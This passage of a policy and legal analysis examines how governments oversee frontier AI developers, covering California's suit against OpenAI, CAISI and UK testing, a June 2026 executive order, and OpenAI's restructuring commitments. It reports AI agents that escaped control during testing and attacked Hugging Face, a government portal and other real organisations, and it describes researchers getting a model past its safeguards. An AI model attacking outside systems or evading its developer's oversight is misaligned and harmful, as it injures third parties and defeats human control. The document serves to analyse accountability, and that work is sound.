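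The assurance of constant oversight looks like the state's best target, because evidence can disprove it. If agents attacked another company for more than two days and OpenAI found out from the victim, a judge may well doubt that anyone was watching constantly. A promise of "robust" monitoring is closer to puffery. Much will depend on OpenAI's exact words and when it used them. OpenAI could also argue that its oversight existed but failed, and that a promise to watch doesn't guarantee seeing everything.

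OpenAI may have a better defence on the question of who was deceived. ChatGPT subscribers may not care how the company tests models they cannot buy. Business customers probably care more, since a company that cannot contain its own agents might not keep their data safe either. But the agents would have attacked Hugging Face whatever OpenAI had told the public, so the harm to Hugging Face did not result from believing OpenAI's assurances.

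That mismatch helps explain the second claim, public nuisance, which needs no misleading statement. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that a public nuisance under California law affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe development and testing let agents into other people's systems, and that the potential harm outweighs the social value of the testing. Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) quotes Bonta at his press conference: "Whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple." He said businesses should not build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards.

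Courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance extends beyond its traditional subjects, such as pollution and blocked roads. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court rejected the theory in a case about opioid marketing. California is therefore a fairly good place to bring such a claim, but applying nuisance law to software tests is new.

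The figure of 80 incidents, which most reports repeat, also needs careful reading. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* described these as "at least 80 reported cyber incidents". IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI itself reported the cases and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. An agent could presumably escape its instructions without attacking anyone.

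### What the state wants and what OpenAI answers

California is asking for injunctions, the return of money or property that OpenAI gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

The size of the penalties depends on what counts as a violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control against both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. Courts can instead count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its many misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants. The deception claim could therefore bring far larger penalties than a count of incidents suggests, if the state can identify the statements and the people they reached.

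An injunction would matter more for safety. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Since the attack, OpenAI has said it is doing much of this anyway, with tighter controls on agents and more isolated environments. A court order would make those measures legally binding, so OpenAI could not quietly drop them if its next model fell behind schedule.

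Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, sees a second possible benefit. He told Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that this depends on the case not settling before trial. The state claims that its subpoenas did not produce such an account, because OpenAI answered them with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications.

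OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had not found another incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face. The state replies that an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June. Both claims could be true, since the June intrusion may have been serious but less severe than the Hugging Face incident in July.

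Pusateri also complained that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI laboratories had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He listed what OpenAI had done since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. The complaint about being singled out is a weak defence. If OpenAI misled the public about its own testing, the fact that other companies also lose control of their agents doesn't excuse it, and OpenAI should have foreseen a problem that every laboratory knows about. The complaint is stronger as a policy argument, because an order against one developer leaves its competitors free to test as they like. Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety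 Failures*.

### Other cases and the federal inquiry

Florida had sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 on a more conventional theory. *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (Associated Press, 2026) reports the state's claim that the company marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. The state's Attorney General brought the case under its deceptive practices act and common law. Eight more states sued in October over harm to ChatGPT's users. The people allegedly deceived in these cases are also the people allegedly hurt, so the states should find it easier to show that the statements mattered. But the suits concern a product on sale and would do little about the testing of unreleased models.

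An FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency has an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers. Myrow describes it as following the Hugging Face attack, while Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Such inquiries can take years, and the FTC has not said that any developer broke the law. The inquiry's main advantage is its reach, because the FTC could compare what several companies told the public with what they did, and any order would apply nationwide.

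Other states may not wait. Fifteen have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, Myrow reports. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, shows that the coalition also wants disclosure and contends that OpenAI failed to test its technology responsibly. Asking a company to preserve records is a modest step, but without them nobody can prove that an assurance was false when the company gave it.

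A developer may also be liable for breaking its own safety framework where a statute requires the company to follow it, without proof that the broken commitment misled anyone. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its safety commitments when it launched the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026) notes that SB 53 had by then made those commitments legally binding.

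### Whether companies will promise less

A company cannot be sued for breaking a specific promise it never made, so its lawyers will notice that promising "constant oversight" is riskier than promising "appropriate oversight", and that saying nothing is safer still. After the ruling in Kasky's case, Nike withheld its next report on corporate responsibility and did not publish another until 2005. Those reports had given outsiders some information about its factories, so the lawsuit temporarily reduced what they could learn. Anthropic's move from a pledge to a set of goals also makes it harder to show that the company broke a promise, though it gave other reasons for the change and there is no need to assume that liability motivated it.

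Plaintiffs can use a company's warnings about danger against it, just as they can use its reassurances. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. The opening of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites Amodei's estimate that there is a 25% chance of AI going very badly, and a statement in Anthropic's share registration documents that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. California likewise uses OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, as evidence that the company knew the risks.

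There are limits to how little a developer can say about safety. Business customers ask how a supplier handles risk before they sign a contract. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose material risks to investors, and may face lawsuits if it leaves them out. Saying less also wouldn't protect a developer from a nuisance claim. OpenAI made a new promise on 16 September, after the attack and while state officials were already taking an interest in it. Reuters reported that OpenAI's framework for disclosing incidents promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". OpenAI published this promise even though it gives regulators another statement to use against the company if it conceals an incident.

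The harm from liability also depends on which statements it leads companies to stop making. If a company stops claiming oversight that it doesn't have, the public loses only false reassurance. Losing a sincere but ambitious promise, such as Anthropic's original pause pledge, is worse, because the promise might have influenced the company's decisions even though nobody could enforce it. Regulators can limit that loss by suing companies that falsely describe their current practices, but not companies that miss a goal and admit it. California's deception claim mostly follows this approach, since it challenges assurances about how OpenAI was already running its tests. A developer that publishes nothing about its testing would still avoid such a claim, unless a legislature required it to publish.

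## Government testing without the power to block a release

Deception law applies only to what a developer tells the public. Officials who want to know more can test the models themselves. The American and British governments both do this, often before a model's release, but their testers cannot block the release.

An American company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so a slow review keeps the drug off the market and costs the company money. CAISI has no such power over AI models. A developer can launch on the day it planned even if CAISI is slow, finds something alarming, or never receives the model. If CAISI hasn't finished its review by then, the government loses its chance to influence the release.

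Approval also requires more of the government than review does. An agency that can refuse a model needs a standard for refusing it, and a company whose model is refused will want reasons and a court in which to challenge them. An agency that only reviews models can do without these, so review is quicker to set up and easier for companies to accept.

### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, made its first agreements in August 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda of understanding that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI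 testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls the new agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put fast innovation ahead of guardrails.

Most of the known terms come from *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and do related research. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST did not break that figure down by company or disclose how often a developer changed something as a result.

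It is also unclear how either side would end an agreement, because NIST did not say how long the agreements last, how much notice a party must give, or what happens if a developer withholds a model. It did describe the product improvements it hopes for as "voluntary". No federal statute obliges a developer to give CAISI a model, so a company could probably stop supplying new ones, and CAISI could stop testing them, without breaking the law. Some terms may still be binding. A developer that hands over a model with its safeguards removed will want enforceable promises of confidentiality, which could outlast the testing.

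### From early access to release

A developer about to launch a model that is unusually good at hacking may give CAISI early access, often to a version with weaker safeguards or none. The released version refuses many dangerous requests, and separate filters catch some of those it would have answered. Testers who saw only refusals would learn how good the safeguards were, but not what the model could do for someone who got around them or stole it. Testers may also try to get past the safeguards on the finished product.

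Some of this work can take place in classified facilities, where evaluators can use information they could not show most of the developer's staff. Experts from other agencies can also take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

After testing a model, CAISI can tell the developer what it found, though it may have to leave out classified details. The developer might strengthen a filter, retrain the model, offer it to fewer customers, postpone the launch or change nothing. No published term requires the developer to explain its choice, and the public may never learn that it had to decide how to respond.

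In late 2024, CAISI and its British counterpart published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But in June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order, according to unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal, as relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

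Some results still become public through CAISI's partners. In October, Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers, published a chemistry test that it had built with the centre. The test has 600 questions on topics with both legitimate and harmful uses, and Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous. This finding is about models in general, so customers can't learn from it what CAISI found in any particular one.

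### The executive order of June 2026

Trump created a second testing scheme on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Several agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework with developers. A model whose abilities pass a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

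The label identifies models that the government would like to see early, but it puts no duty on the developer. A participating developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will receive the model next.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners. Fortune (2026) described them as coming before a "broader release", but the public could wait considerably longer. Thirty days is also a maximum, so the order would allow a developer to offer only two days.

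An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days. Trump was due to sign that version in late May but held off after the industry and David Sacks objected, according to a consultant cited in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Some industry officials wanted only 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington consultancy. Fourteen days looks too short, because later that month Anthropic and the government took 18 days to settle a dispute over one way of bypassing one model's safeguards, even though they were treating it as an emergency.

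The scheme's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so it is narrower than the word "frontier" suggests. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, although CAISI could still examine such a model under its own agreements. CAISI does not have a leading role in the scheme; the agencies in charge need only consult the Commerce Department, through NIST.

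The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check on errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, while leaving the final decision to government officials. These centres already have secure facilities and, unlike the auditors that the Accord's signatories promised to hire, do not depend on developers for money. The paper also asks NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order has none. The lack of criteria may matter more to companies than the lack of an outside check, because early access to a powerful model is valuable and officials help decide who gets it.

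*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) calls the scheme "voluntary in form" but points to how much machinery it creates. Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. This limits only what officials can do under section 3. Another clause preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws, and ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to take a model off the market.

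### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ran out at the beginning of August. On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete, but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). White House staff went over it with companies the next day, and Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them. In Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), three unnamed sources said that only participating companies would receive the details.

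The framework was still secret in September, as CBS News reported, and there is no sign of its release by early December.

The government has good reason to keep the test questions and thresholds in such a scheme secret. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they do well on familiar questions without having the general ability. Published questions would soon be useless, and a published threshold might show hostile governments which hacking skills worry American officials most. But this doesn't justify hiding the procedure. The White House could publish how long testing lasts, who receives the results and what a developer may do if it disagrees, without revealing the questions. Currently, nobody outside the process can tell whether a participating company has followed the framework.

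### The British institute

Britain's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI, which covers sharing technical information with the UK AI Security Institute, is expressly voluntary and not legally binding. The institute differs from CAISI mainly in how much it tells the public.

In August 2026 it disclosed that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had behaved in unsanctioned ways during its tests. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that the models attacked "real people and organizations". The testers discovered this by giving the models a task and watching what they did. A questionnaire for the developer, or an audit of its written procedures, would probably not have revealed it.

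The disclosure was also awkward for the institute because the attacks happened in its own tests. A government that tests powerful models takes on some of the risk it is trying to measure, and presumably more when the safeguards are off. Publishing the finding let other laboratories check their test environments for the same weakness. It also gave customers and legislators something specific to ask the two companies about, which matters more in Britain because the institute has little other leverage over American developers.

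### Whether review changes a release

Supporters of government testing argue that it can work even when officials have no power to block a release. A developer would rather hear about a flaw from a friendly tester than from an attacker, so it fixes what the tester finds. Officials learn what upcoming models can do and can prepare, for instance by protecting government networks before a model with new hacking skills goes on sale. They can also ask a company to wait, and the company may agree to stay on good terms with them.

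There is decent evidence that government testing can lead to early fixes even without the power to block a release. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI reported that it corrected them within one business day. Officials did not have to threaten the company, because both sides wanted the flaws fixed. But the fix was easy and the product was already on sale, so the case is little help in predicting whether a developer would give up a valuable launch.

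GPT-5.6, which OpenAI launched in the summer of 2026, is a harder case. In late June, after OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month, two White House offices asked the company to limit the release to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. According to The Information, Altman told his staff that complying was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

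OpenAI began on 26 June with a preview for about 20 companies. It said it had "shared" their participation with the government, but *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the government had approved them. The difference matters because officials who could strike names off the list would have some control over the release, rather than only reviewing it. On 8 July, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that a full launch would follow the next day, after technical testing and talks between officials and OpenAI's executives.

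A developer restricted a release for about two weeks at the government's request, without any legal order. A White House official then denied that there had been any approval. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the official as saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

That was probably legally correct, but OpenAI might still have felt it had little choice. Two weeks before the preview, the Commerce Department had shown what it could do to a company that refused.

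### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

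The trigger came from Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor and also a competitor, rather than from a government test. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing, and Amazon's chief executive then told senior officials. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) gives two conflicting accounts of what happened next. Sacks claimed that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused". A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat.

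If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused officials' request and the model came down only when the government used a legal power, the case counts against relying on informal pressure. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that likewise describes Anthropic resisting requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If so, OpenAI's cooperation two weeks later is weak evidence that companies will comply with a request alone, because OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its best model.

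The government may also have overreacted. Anthropic says it tested the technique on older and weaker models and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration of an attack. The company had an incentive to play the problem down, but government testers could check its claim, and an official who had seen their results might have chosen a milder remedy.

CAISI played a part in ending the ban. Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts harmless coding work more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. On 26 June, the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited group, which Anthropic described as "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Fortune, 2026). Bove puts their number at more than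 100 American companies and federal agencies. The remaining controls on Fable 5 ended on 30 June.

During those weeks the government had something close to approval power over two models, though Congress had not designed that power for approving models. CAISI's opinion mattered because its parent department could keep the models off the market. CAISI's other evaluations rarely have that power behind them, at least openly.

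Officials can also pressure a company without a test result or an order. In the spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give 70 more organizations access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model that 50 already had. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a newsletter article, reports that the White House cited national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the government as well. The second reason has more to do with the government's interests as a customer than with safety. An agency with formal approval power would have to show that its statute allowed it to consider that reason, but an official applying informal pressure would not.

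Informal pressure is a weak substitute for approval, mainly because it can delay a harmless model as easily as a dangerous one and works best on companies that need something from the government. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and, as Bove notes, still relied heavily on federal contracts. A developer with no such plans or contracts might ignore the same request.

After the ban ended, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to lend staff and computing power for the tests, and to report serious bypasses quickly. These promises are unilateral, and Anthropic made them just after losing its best model for more than two weeks. It also called for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers, with a durable and transparent process for government involvement in releases. The request is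 partly self-interested, since equal rules would also bind its competitors. But with a published approval process, a company would at least know what it had to prove before launch, even if the government sometimes refused approval.

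## Agreements that a government can enforce against a developer

A government without approval power over AI models can still get binding promises from a developer if it controls something else the developer needs. That might be a contract to supply a ministry, a licence to export technology, or consent to a foreign investment or a change of corporate structure. Officials grant it on conditions, and the company accepts them if refusing would leave it worse off. The conditions may have little to do with the law that gave the officials their power. In October 2025, for example, California and Delaware got promises about AI safety from OpenAI while applying charity law.

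### How two states gained leverage over OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. From 2019 it raised money through a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* explains that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless the company converted to a more conventional structure. Its first plan for converting would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

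A charity cannot simply give its assets to investors. State attorneys general enforce that rule because a charity's beneficiaries are usually too scattered to enforce it themselves. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents its beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The nonprofit also holds assets in California, whose attorney general supervises charitable assets under a state statute. Neither office had special authority over AI, but either could have challenged OpenAI's restructuring in court, and even a weak case might have delayed the funding.

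OpenAI never conceded that its plans were unlawful. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". By then it had agreed, after talks with both offices, to leave the nonprofit in control. The attorneys general won that change without proving a violation because OpenAI needed its restructuring to go unchallenged. Two months after the deal closed, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment.

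Some critics wanted the states to push harder. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, had argued that the attorneys general should make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent nonprofit. LAist reports that the coalition cited Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that also started as a nonprofit, as a precedent. OpenAI might well have fought that demand in court, so the states would have risked getting nothing.

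### The terms on safety

OpenAI and the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Department of Justice, 2025) on 27 October 2025. The next day Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced a Statement of No Objection based on nearly the same commitments. OpenAI's business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company that must consider the public's interests as well as its shareholders'. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the corporation and appoints its directors.

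California's memorandum reads like a contract, despite its title. Its signatories confirmed that they could bind their organisations, disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

The strongest safety term concerns the Safety and Security Committee, a group of the nonprofit's directors that oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The business also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security, and to send California a copy. The states therefore secured a power to block a model, but it belongs to OpenAI's directors rather than the attorneys general.

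When dealing with safety and security, the business's own directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. In an ordinary public benefit corporation, the board decides how to weigh the company's mission against those interests.

OpenAI must also give California 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to certain changes, including a change of control or of the business's mission. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposed change at the nonprofit's expense. He can't veto it, but 21 days should be long enough to ask a judge to stop it. OpenAI must give advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority too, though the memorandum sets no number of days.

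Finally, the nonprofit needed some directors who were not on the business's board, because nearly all of its directors sat on both. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, already served only on the nonprofit's board. At least one more director had to do so within a year.

| Term | How precise it is | Who can check it | What an attorney general could ask a court to do |
|---|---|---|---|
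| Safety committee's powers | Clear on halting a release; "safety and security" has no definition | The committee; California, which receives its contract with the business | Restore a power that OpenAI had taken away, though probably not make the committee use it |
| Directors' duty to consider only the mission | Clear, but it concerns their reasons | Fellow directors; an attorney general who obtains board records | Find a breach of duty, if the records show what moved the directors |
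| Notice of major changes | 21 days for listed events | The attorney general's office, once it learns of the event | Hold up or undo the change |
| Second nonprofit-only director | A number and a deadline | Anyone who compares the two boards | Order OpenAI to fill the seat |

The memorandum sets no fines, so an attorney general who finds a breach has to sue, or at least threaten to. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring on condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts, and he reserved all his rights, so he could also try to reopen the whole transaction if OpenAI had hidden something important. But investors have since committed tens of billions of dollars, and a judge is unlikely to undo the restructuring over a late report. For a small breach, the office has few options that are stronger than a letter but short of a lawsuit.

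OpenAI could also argue that some of the memorandum's terms only described its plans in 2025. The memorandum introduces the terms with "It is therefore agreed", but it calls them "representations", a word lawyers normally use for statements of fact. The argument would be weak for the notice clause, which specifies what OpenAI "will provide" and when. It might work better for a vaguer term, such as the one under which OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others.

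### What OpenAI did in the first year

Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, that the safety committee had formally requested delays to two models, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report that lawyers at two advocacy groups wrote for a coalition of critics, quotes this testimony and rates OpenAI compliant on the power to halt releases. The testimony is good evidence that the power is real, though the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

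On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board as the second nonprofit-only director. Christiano is a prominent AI safety researcher who once led alignment research at OpenAI. After his appointment, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors sat on both boards. The nine include David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July and whose companies are OpenAI customers.

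The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website marking the agreement's first anniversary, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". EyesOnOpenAI probably publishes the site. The site describes a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its own, and the criticism it quotes from that letter nearly matches the wording in *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), an Economic Security Project press release about the coalition's letter of the same month.

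Whether Christiano meets even the minimum is slightly uncertain. California's memorandum requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP being the nonprofit) to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read strictly, "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025 and would have had to leave the business's board, which excludes Christiano. Delaware's version, as its Department of Justice describes it, doesn't include the word "current". The looser reading, which counts Christiano, is probably right, since a newcomer should be more independent than a director who has just left the business's board.

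Two separate directors out of eleven can ask awkward questions but cannot outvote the other nine. The fault is mostly in the term, because Bonta and Jennings asked for one more separate director and OpenAI supplied one. To get a nonprofit board that could outvote the people who run the business, they needed to ask for a majority of separate directors.

The Report Card is less convincing when it marks OpenAI down for removing safety from its mission. The mission statement that omits "safely" is in a tax form for 2024, before the agreement existed. The memorandum preserved the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain rates that term as kept.

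The critics have a better case on staffing. The memorandum requires the business to supply the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably requests, and the nonprofit's board has the final word if they disagree. If the nonprofit requests nothing, the business doesn't have to supply anything under this term. The Report Card therefore overstates the duty when it claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the safety committee properly. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has anyone dedicated to overseeing the business, and the committee's members are all part-time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the business "ensures safety". OpenAI could be fully complying with this term while the nonprofit does very little of the oversight the states wanted.

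The Hugging Face attack raised the same problem about the directors' duty. According to the Not For Private Gain coalition, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cyber evaluation on 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The coalition rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission.

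That rating may be too harsh, because the duty applies to directors, including the members of the safety committee, and not to engineers. If nobody told the directors about the warnings in June, they made no decision that could have breached it. Outsiders don't know what the committee heard before the attack, though OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation. A rule about how directors decide needs a second rule about what staff must tell them. The memorandum comes closest to such a rule by letting Kolter attend the business's board meetings and receive whatever safety information its directors get.

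### The subpoenas

Under the memorandum, OpenAI must make senior people available to meet California's attorney general every quarter and give his office timely information about its operations. The office still needed compulsory powers. At the start of October, Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI for information about cyber incidents and risks involving its models (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

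On 2 November, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's Department of Justice had since served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a year after approving the restructuring. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean that OpenAI has broken any of its commitments.

A state does not need an agreement to send a subpoena. Alabama, which had no part in the restructuring, subpoenaed OpenAI over possible breaches of its consumer protection laws, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Delaware has an advantage because Jennings represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, which gives her a particular reason to request the safety committee's minutes and find out whether the June warnings reached it. The minutes would also be the best evidence of whether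 the directors fulfilled their duty.

When California sued OpenAI in November, Attorney General Bonta pleaded unfair competition and public nuisance instead of a breach of the memorandum. The choice makes sense because the Unfair Competition Law carries civil penalties, whereas a claim under the memorandum would require him to show which term OpenAI broke. The terms are mostly about who holds power inside the company, and none of them requires OpenAI to keep its test environments secure.

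### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

A government can also bargain as a customer. A department that buys AI models could require outside testing or quick reporting of incidents in its contracts, without a new statute. But it could also use its buying power to demand fewer safeguards, as the US Defense Department did in early 2026.

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic did not allow the military to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, directed that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to remove its two restrictions.

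Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to change its mind. He threatened to cancel its contract, to declare it a supply-chain risk, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry. When Anthropic refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. That label is meant to keep compromised technology out of military systems. It threatened Anthropic's sales to every company that works for the Pentagon, and those sales mattered far more to Anthropic than the contract did.

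The Pentagon argued that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how the armed forces operate, and that the law already forbids illegal surveillance. This argument is serious, since few people would want a missile manufacturer to choose the targets. Anthropic answered that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons alone, and that the law did not yet address AI's ability to combine scattered, legally obtained data into a detailed picture of someone's life. A manufacturer is also entitled to say what its product cannot safely do. Anthropic's two limits were narrow, and the department could have bought a different model.

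Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the department had relied on two statutes with different routes for appeal. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction. She found that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public stance. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation made under the other statute. It thought the harm to one company mattered less than the risk of judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict, and it set an early hearing for May. Both rulings were provisional and left open whether the designation was lawful.

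There would be little to object to if the Pentagon had only dropped the contract, because a customer may take its business elsewhere. But with the designation, the Pentagon also tried to drive away Anthropic's other customers. A developer that has seen this happen may hesitate to put its own limits into a government contract, even though only a contract would make those limits binding on the government too.

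OpenAI reached a deal for classified work within hours of the deadline, and said that the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to disclose whether the safety committee reviewed that contract. The answer matters because the directors of the business had promised California and Delaware that they would ignore revenue when considering safety or security issues, including any the contract raised.

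### The limits of bargaining with one company at a time

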